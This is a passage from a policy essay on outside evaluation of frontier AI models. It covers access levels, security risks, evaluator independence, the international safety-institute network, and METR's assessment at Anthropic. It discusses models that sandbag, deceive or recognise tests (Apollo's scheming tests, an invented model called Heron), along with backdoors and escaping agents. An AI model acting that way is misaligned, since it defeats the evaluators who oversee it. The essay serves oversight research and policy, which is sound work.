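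It remains unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. Politico described a request and said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organisations and working with the US government to admit more partners, including foreign ones. This suggests the government was involved from the start, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was following an instruction or anticipating one.

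The practical loss also varied by model. Once Opus 5.5 was on general sale, the institute could presumably use it like any other customer, with the filters on. It could not get Mythos 5.1 that way, and that model had looser safeguards and mattered more for testing hacking ability.

UK AISI therefore needs permission from the developer and, in effect, from the US government. The US had some reason to ask allies to wait briefly while it repaired government networks first. But British hospitals and power companies use much of the same software, and the reported request set no deadline for finishing the American tests.

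The reversal restored access but did not guarantee it. Narayan's planned changes to British law, as Butcher describes them, would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not give UK AISI a right of access to any model. Britain could create that right by law, as the EU has done for its AI Office. If the US then objected to a British demand for access, the company might delay its launch in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the EU.

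### Joint tests by ten institutes

In May 2026 European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security testing, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). On 30 June Britain and Germany published a joint statement on AI safety and security. The widest arrangement is the international network of AI safety institutes, which took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025.

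The network has ten members and has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues read the reports on all three and recorded what each institute did.

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the November 2024 pilot, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran a test in 14 languages and found that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report mentions "input" from other members but does not name them.

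In February 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise on safety in ten languages, with Japan as co-lead. Britain led a separate part on hacking. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. Its scores differed from the human reviewers' judgments more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages.

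The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and Britain again led on hacking. The United States did not take part. Automated scorers and people now disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The first two exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and they used models whose weights anyone could download, at least for research. Neither gave the members a say in whether a company should release a new model.

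| Institutes | Part in the exercises where the reports record a role | Design of new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led all or part of all three, and ran models each time | In all three |
| United States and Japan | Each led all or part of one exercise out of two, and ran models only in that one | Only in the exercise they led |
| Australia | Never led, but ran models in both of its exercises | In both |
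| France | Never led; ran models in one exercise out of two | In both |
| South Korea | Never led; ran models in one exercise out of two | In one |
| EU AI Office | Never led; ran models in one exercise out of two | None recorded |
| Kenya | Never led; no model runs recorded in two exercises | In one |
| Canada | Never led; no model runs recorded in two exercises | None recorded |

Institutes ran models in all eight recorded roles in which they led an exercise or part of one, but in only five of the other 14. The EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed. Canada translated, marked answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model.

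Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools those tasks needed. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guides. The reports list Kenyan staff as co-authors, but they don't record Kenya running any model or having a right to repeat the tests. Three other institutes also contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, and all three ran models.

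### The twelve African projects

The joint tests are half of the study. For the other half, Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately classified each project by who had authority over its design, who had authority over its infrastructure and how independent the African participants were, then settled their differences by discussion.

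In four projects, outsiders held most or all of both kinds of authority. Two were Kenya's contributions to the joint tests. In the third, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who did all the analysis. The researchers used one standard graphics card, so a shortage of powerful computers does not explain why the hospitals took no part in the analysis. The fourth project, by Georgia Tech and Google Research, tested medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries and had no author from an African institution.

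Five projects had African-led design but no secure resources for running models. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, led three of them. Its Uhura benchmark relied partly on free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tested. AfroBench covered 64 African languages using credits from OpenAI and Google, and IrokoBench drew on support from five short-term sources. The other two projects ran no models. One was a Kenyan critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and the other was a review of AI in African universities, led from Rwanda.

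The remaining three came closest to controlling their own work. Lelapa AI in South Africa built and tested a small language model, though on computers that Microsoft provided for free and could withdraw. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to study speech recognition and needed only about 20 hours on powerful graphics processors. A South African university team labelled more than 115,000 tweets with volunteers' help, using its own machines and paid cloud services. Adan and colleagues rate only Sunbird AI and the university team as highly independent.

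None of the twelve teams documented access to a company's model before release. The most independent teams worked with models they had built or adapted, which is different from checking a frontier developer's claims.

### Taking part without control

Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give participants authority over it. In their African cases, teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, as they partly acknowledge, because they define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without the means to run tests was bound to score lower.

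The joint exercises are a better test of the conclusion, but their records are incomplete. Reports may leave out some countries' roles, and they tend to describe the leaders' work more fully. Kenya and Canada may also have chosen to let others run the models. Canada, a rich country, does not appear to have been excluded, and neither does the United States, whose only recorded role in the second exercise was giving input on the hacking analysis.

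The errors in automated scoring are also hard to interpret. Adan and colleagues note that in the third exercise the scorers did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over them, but accept that this doesn't prove a cause. But in the second exercise, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan was a co-lead and ran its own tests. Japan's control gave it the means to investigate, though not a good scorer. As far as the public record shows, Kenya did not have those means.

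The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim. Kenya's experts could decide what a realistic phishing task looked like, but the published record shows no way for them to change how the answers were scored or to run the task on a newer model. UK AISI had led and run models in all three exercises, yet it still lost access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Developers can withhold unreleased models at will, so even Britain lacks full infrastructure authority over its tests of them.

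### The cost of testing everything everywhere

Giving all ten institutes full control would be expensive. Ten institutes with UK AISI's budget would cost about $800 million a year, and many of their automated tests would repeat one another. Testing would also be either slow or less secure. Suppose each institute wanted two weeks with Heron, the model that the invented company Larkfield plans to release on 1 June. If they took turns, Larkfield would have to hand over a finished model in mid-January. If they all tested at once, ten teams would need access with the safeguards off, and each would be another place where an agent could escape or a thief could steal credentials. The July incident happened at UK AISI, one of the best-funded institutes.

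Some repetition is worthwhile because a second team can catch a mistake such as Larkfield's low token limit. In the second joint exercise, Australia and Japan both ran independent tests alongside Singapore's. But a tenth team running the same hacking tasks would probably add much less than a team that knew how fraud works in Nairobi.

Specialisation is therefore sensible, and some countries are better suited to particular work than others. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, even argues that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI. The joint tests divided much of the work by stage, with Kenya writing tasks and Singapore running and scoring them. Dividing it by subject would give each member more control. For example, Kenya could lead the fraud tests, including scoring, while Britain led the hacking tests.

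Adan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which each participant would lead at least one subject, get direct access to the models, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. They also want written access terms that last several years, and automated scorers to be checked in every language. This would cost more than the present arrangement, since Kenya would need computers and staff to run its part, but far less than ten complete programmes.

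It would also require members to share what they find. A country that leaves biological testing to an ally needs the results before a model is released, in enough detail to act on them. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States promised this kind of exchange, but two years later the White House was asking companies to keep models from the British, and the American centre had stopped publishing its findings on advanced models. A government that relies on a partner's tests should keep enough staff and computing power to check some of them and to take over if the partner stops sharing, though it would still need a developer willing to provide the model.

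## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and do

The developer decides whether to invite a private evaluator such as METR, which version of the model it gets, how long it has access and which documents it sees. These terms limit what the evaluator can find. A private evaluator also has no government minister to lobby for it if it loses access, whereas a British minister could lobby to restore UK AISI's access to Mythos 5.1.

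### When developers want an outside test

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three uses for outside evaluators in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can check a developer's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can also test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity.

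The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, or when the developer is relying on a new kind of safeguard. Outside assessment may also help with highly specialised or classified subjects, where the developer may lack the necessary data or experts. For a model far from any threshold, the Forum thinks a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough. It wants outsiders to receive only the information they need.

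This approach would save scarce experts for the models that most need them. But the developer uses its own tests to judge how far a model is from a threshold, and those tests may be wrong. Larkfield, the invented developer, might have concluded from Heron's score of 40% that a light check was enough. A reviewer who saw the low token limit could have spotted the problem, but would have missed it if Larkfield had decided that the reviewer didn't need that detail.

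### From contract to published report

UK AISI and Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025. Apollo is a private evaluator that looks for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. An entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) appears to describe these tests. It lists strategic deception, scheming and evaluation awareness in Apollo's scope, and self-preservation in UK AISI's. Tests with this scope can't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the evaluators could not vouch for the model as a whole.

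Once the scope is set, the parties draw up a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that it cover access, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence and legal protection, but warns that the parties may struggle to predict all the access the evaluator will need. An unexpected result during the evaluation may call for a document that nobody thought to list, so a good contract includes a way to request more access.

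The evaluator then receives a snapshot, a saved version of the model from some point in its development. UK AISI got an early snapshot on 22 September, according to the Institute's entry. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for snapshots as close as possible to the release version, with the same tools and settings. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training.

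Outside evaluators often have little time with a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is about a quarter of the 20 business days in the European Code of Practice. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun those that failed. Longer testing requires more supervision by the developer's staff and may delay the release.

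Documents help an evaluator interpret its results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This attestation is weaker evidence than the results themselves, because METR had to take OpenAI's word for it, but a false one would embarrass OpenAI if the records came out.

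Apollo found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but warned that the model might have recognised the tests. UK AISI investigated the causes of the behaviour it saw by removing or changing key features of the test environment.

The last step before publication is usually the developer's review of the draft. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for removal, but does not let them hide unfavourable findings such as poor performance. If it redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. According to the Institute's entry, the evaluators could publish independently after a company review and possible redactions, and the company wrote its own summary of their main findings.

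### Four questions about Heron

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it wants to know. Suppose Quill, the invented evaluator, has only an ordinary customer account for Heron and wants to know whether the model can break into a certain test network. If Heron returns the flag hidden there, Quill knows that it can. A failure is less informative, because the model may lack the skill or a safety filter may have stopped it halfway.

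Quill next tests whether Heron could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The public version refuses all 200 of Quill's questions, so Quill learns that the safeguards block direct requests but can't tell whether Heron could answer them. Larkfield then provides a version without safety training, which answers 150 of the 200 correctly. Anyone who got around the safeguards might get similar help.

Access to Heron's internals matters when Quill suspects that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that scores 30% because it can do no better may give the same answers as one that is holding back. Quill could train Heron briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. It could also examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, for patterns that researchers associate with deception. Both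 methods require more access than ordinary queries provide, and neither is certain to work.

Quill's last question is whether Larkfield ever ran its hacking test with more than 2 million tokens per task and got a higher score. Quill would need Larkfield's internal test records to answer this, since even complete access to Heron would not be enough.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues classify an evaluator's access by how deeply the evaluator can examine the model, what information it gets and how much time it has. Model access may be "black-box" (the evaluator sends queries and reads the output), "grey-box" (it also gets limited access to the internals) or "white-box" (it can inspect and change the internals freely). The information covers training data, the set-up of the released product, and the developer's own tests and safeguards.

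They then combine the three dimensions into levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; chain of thought; earlier snapshots; a version without safety training; safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; the probabilities it gives them | All activations; custom training methods; direct testing of the safety filters |
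| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); sensitive topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; how well the safeguards perform | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings of the released product | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
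| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the test result |
| Wording in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

Deeper access can save time by letting evaluators see word probabilities. Suppose Heron must answer yes or no when asked whether to hide a mistake, and it says yes once in a thousand times. If Quill asks 500 times through ordinary queries, it has a 61% chance of never seeing a yes (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). It would need about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With Level 2 access, Quill can read the one-in-a-thousand probability after a single query, provided that Heron answers without reasoning first.

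But no dimension fully replaces another. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and evaluators could read every document about the model and still be unable to find the trigger by querying it. Extra documents also help little if a team has only five days to read them and run its tests.

The last row of the table is an interpretation of the Code by Charnock and colleagues, who think Level 1 is the least access a signatory must give. The Code calls for "appropriate" access and says this can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but it does not define these in terms of snapshots or activations. On their reading, a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be far too short, although the Code's duties allow for exceptions and the AI Office had no enforcement powers in 2025.

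Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide Level 2 access. Companies had offered most parts of it before, though not always together. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model by January 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that tests through an API, the interface software uses to query a model, miss some systemic risks. It supported the EU rules that now let the Commission demand a model's weights.

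The access levels do not yet have fixed definitions. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in Level 1, but a security report that adopted the same three levels four months later put both in Level 2. A contract for "Level 1 access" would still need to list what that included.

### AEF-1 and the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The evaluators' network, the AI Evaluator Forum, has also set out the conditions they need in a standard called AEF-1, released at a launch event advertised in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues wrote the standard, and its first version dates from December 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions, evaluators must be able to make open-ended queries and should ideally have access to the model's internals. They must also have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests,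 and enough time to be thorough. The evaluator must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

SecureBio, which helped to develop the standard, lists further requirements on conflicts of interest, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information. In its own practice, it does not allow funding to depend on the results. It reports which model versions it tested, when it had access to them and whether any limits affected its judgement of the risk.

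The September 2025 tests predate AEF-1, so the standard did not apply to them, but they are a useful test case. Apollo could observe the behaviour of a pre-release version of the model, which probably meets the standard's minimum for access. It is less clear that Apollo had the "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" that AEF-1 also requires. Apollo was testing whether the model deceives people. If the model behaved well because it recognised a test, its outputs alone might not reveal this. The model's activations or transcripts of Anthropic's internal tests could have helped.

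A week was probably too short for the same reason. Apollo had a specific doubt about its own result, and with three more weeks it could have built less recognisable tests to resolve that doubt. The tests do better on transparency, because Anthropic disclosed the short access period in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release. The right to publish independently also fits AEF-1, as long as any redactions protected secrets and did not soften the findings.

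Words such as "sufficient" in AEF-1 leave a lot of room for interpretation. An evaluator offered poor access can accept it and disclose the limits, as SecureBio does. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't give the evaluator more time. AEF-1 also doesn't help groups that no developer invites to evaluate its models.

### The developers' security objection

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Competitors and foreign governments want to steal model weights, and an evaluator with weaker security may be an easier target than the developer. Even word probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Records of how testers got past a safeguard would help criminals if they leaked, and a dishonest tester could misuse a version of the model that refuses nothing.

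Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to separate these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and elsewhere, mainly through three workshops. The project covers only closed models.

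Their matrix covers eight kinds of access and eight kinds of security risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access clearly helps an attacker, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table below gives their ratings for six of these kinds of access and five of the risks. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak | Access that outlasts the test |
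|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Queries are among the least dangerous, but with enough of them a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The paper concludes that developers should fit the protections to the type of access and not treat black-box access as safe and white-box access as forbidden.

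The ratings, which the authors call indicative, show how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an evaluator is to cause a leak. Most of the real cases they cite involve other kinds of outsiders, such as customers, contractors and companies whose software connects to a chatbot. The closest case dates from early 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Those researchers had the model's weights and could copy them, but an evaluator who works through an API never holds the weights.

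The proposed protections are mostly standard security practice. Developers would keep sensitive parts of the model in secure enclaves, isolated hardware that outsiders can use without copying what is inside. Evaluators would log in with hardware keys, see only what their test requires and lose access automatically at the end. Contracts would require them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. Evaluators would also have to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues assign most of the technical measures to developers and nearly all the rest to both sides.

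Evaluators can also have their own security checked. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) records an outside auditor's examination of the controls on its testing platform. A Type 1 audit assesses the design of an organisation's security at a given date, and a developer can ask for one before giving an evaluator an account.

Some protections make the test less independent. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries for signs of copying. A developer that reads the queries also learns what the test contains and could train its next model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy from developers as much as developers need it from them, because otherwise the results are hard to trust. SecureBio addresses part of the problem by keeping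 a set of tasks secret, reporting only overall scores and barring companies from training on its tests. A secure enclave could hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run.

### Testing without an invitation

An evaluator can test a model that has already been released to the public without negotiating access. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or whether a known trick gets past its filters. The tester chooses the questions and needs no approval to publish the results. But the tester can't turn off the safety filters, and query limits can leave too few results for a reliable estimate. The test also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

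Testing safeguards means trying to make a model produce what its developer forbids, so a researcher can look like an attacker. Adan and colleagues point out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The company can close the account, which may end months of work. It can also claim that the researcher broke its terms of use or, depending on the country, a law against unauthorised access to computers. Even if few companies ever sue, the threat may be enough to make a doctoral student without a lawyer drop the project.

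A safe harbour would reduce these risks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two commitments. The legal commitment would protect researchers from being sued for good-faith testing if they followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The technical commitment would protect their accounts from suspension, with independent reviewers deciding who qualifies so that companies could not pick only friendly testers. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal protection. Hurel and colleagues include safe harbour clauses among their contract terms, but those would cover only evaluators who have a contract.

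Developers can reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers too. A request for help with a virus looks the same whoever sends it, so the reviewers would have to approve people before they start testing. A company's promise can't stop a public prosecutor from bringing a case or protect a tester whose AI agent breaks into somebody else's computer. It also doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model or a version without filters.

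Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. An evaluator can download one, run it on their own computers, read its activations, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch the test or close the evaluator's account. In practice this is Level 3 access to the model, without the internal documents. Researchers have used it to uncover harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging that queries alone did not reveal. The evaluator still has to follow the licence and pay for the hardware, and the findings may not apply to the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. If the evaluator finds a dangerous ability, the developer can warn users and withdraw the download, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

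## Who chooses, pays and can silence the evaluator

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release. The developer picks the evaluator, so it can prefer one whose methods it already knows. It also sets the terms of access, and it may pay for the work and ask for cuts to the draft. After publication, it decides whether to invite the same evaluator to test the next model. The evaluator knows this, so the developer can influence a report without asking for a better result.

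### What an unfavourable report costs

Quill, the invented evaluator, charges Larkfield $500,000 to test Heron. If Quill reports that Heron is below Larkfield's threshold, it expects an 80% chance of testing Larkfield's next model for the same fee. If it reports Heron's score of 55%, which is above the threshold, it expects a 30% chance. A second developer reads Quill's reports, and Quill thinks reporting the 55% would lower its chance of a job there from 40% to 20%.

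| Quill's expected income from the next round | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's next model | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| The second developer's next model | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total if developers choose and pay | $600,000 | $250,000 |
| Total with random assignment and a common fund | $600,000 | $600,000 |

When developers choose and pay the evaluator, the unfavourable report costs Quill $350,000 in expected income, or 70% of its current fee. Quill could avoid that loss without lying. It could test with the 2 million tokens per task that Larkfield offered, leave the longer test for "future work", and accept a cut that it would otherwise have opposed.

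In the last row, six developers pay into a common fund, and a lottery assigns each developer's next model to one of five qualified evaluators for the same fee. Quill's expected income is 6 × 1/5 × $500,000 = $600,000, whatever it writes about Heron.

The lottery removes Quill's reason to flatter Larkfield but gives it no reason to work hard. Quill could run a cheap test and collect the fee. Suppose the fund also pays a second team to repeat one evaluation in five, and any evaluator caught being careless loses its place in the next round. If the second team always spots carelessness, being careless has an expected cost of 1/5 × $600,000 = $120,000. Quill would then do the job properly if the extra work cost less than $120,000.

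### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists tried something close to this on real auditors in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to do it. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors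 were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers studied all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit such audits. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they gave each plant a randomly chosen auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely a repeat visit was but not which plants would be revisited.

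In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, which they judged by comparing each auditor's readings with the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more truthfully under the new system's incentives.

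Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work if they weren't assigned at random. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

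### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit one plant and threatened auditors with decertification, but nearly three in ten audits were still false. AI evaluation could have the same problem, because many proposals concentrate on evaluators' qualifications and declarations of interest while letting the developer choose and pay the evaluator.

A lottery would be harder to run for AI models. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked for these plants, whereas biological weapons testing has so few specialists that a lottery might be a draw between two of them. A body that appoints evaluators would have to match them to the subject and could use chance only where several were qualified. The small market also makes the conflict of interest worse. A Gujarati auditor who lost one plant could approach hundreds of others, while an AI evaluator that loses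 one leading developer may lose a sixth of its possible clients.

Repeat checks would work for some AI tests. A second team could rerun Quill's hacking tasks on the same snapshot of Heron and would have a good chance of noticing the low token limit. A judgement about how much AI has sped up a company's research is much harder to recheck, because two careful teams can read the same evidence differently. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore suit tests with clear answers but could do harm elsewhere, for instance by rewarding evaluators for agreeing with each other.

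Gujarat's plants also had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and a regulator acted on the readings. The European Commission comes closest to this in AI, since it can appoint its own experts and developers can't veto them. In the United States, a common fund would need the developers' consent, so it could pay Quill but couldn't make Larkfield grant access.

### Money, credits and friendships

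METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, says it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the EU's AI Office. It also accepts large amounts of free tokens from developers. METR would lose no fee by publishing an unfavourable report, but it could lose access, and donors may be less interested in an evaluator that no developer gives access to.

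Apollo Research asks its clients to pay, and says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive a fair market rate until the field develops something better. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investment from organisations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating that developer.

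Apollo's rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a good result, but an evaluator can still hope for repeat business, which caused the whole gap in Quill's calculation. However, Gujarat's auditors did poor work partly because their fees didn't cover the cost of good work, which is one reason to pay evaluators a proper fee.

The two organisations also differ on what they publish. METR negotiates the right to tell readers when a developer has redacted something. Apollo Research starts every new project at its strictest level of confidentiality and publishes more only when it can justify it, because some findings could help people misuse a model. This precaution is reasonable, but it means a gap in one of its reports may come from Apollo's own caution rather than from the developer.

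Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Applying that standard strictly to AI evaluators would be difficult because the field is small, and the people who understand frontier models have often worked, studied or lived with those who build them. Disclosing these ties at least lets readers take them into account.

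Gyges was responding to a pledge that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

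Anthropic described its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The company thinks evaluators should hold no equity in a developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. It is hard to call this setup operationally independent, though METR probably could not see the same material any other way.

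### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it found that the part of the company's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

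Three months after this review, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. If Anthropic behaved like Larkfield in the invented example, the review should have led it not to invite METR back. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but one case can't show how other developers would react or what a harsher review would have led to.

The new work ran from 12 August to 29 October, and the results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.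 METR took no payment and used Anthropic's free tokens mainly to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's explanation that the material also included test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR also found it plausible that the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

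| METR's analysis of the index since October 2025 | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

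Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether the pace has doubled, and these estimates range from less than double to more than double. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the company had crossed it. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

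Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if certain methods have doubled the pace of research at one company, publishing them could spread the danger that METR was assessing. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart.

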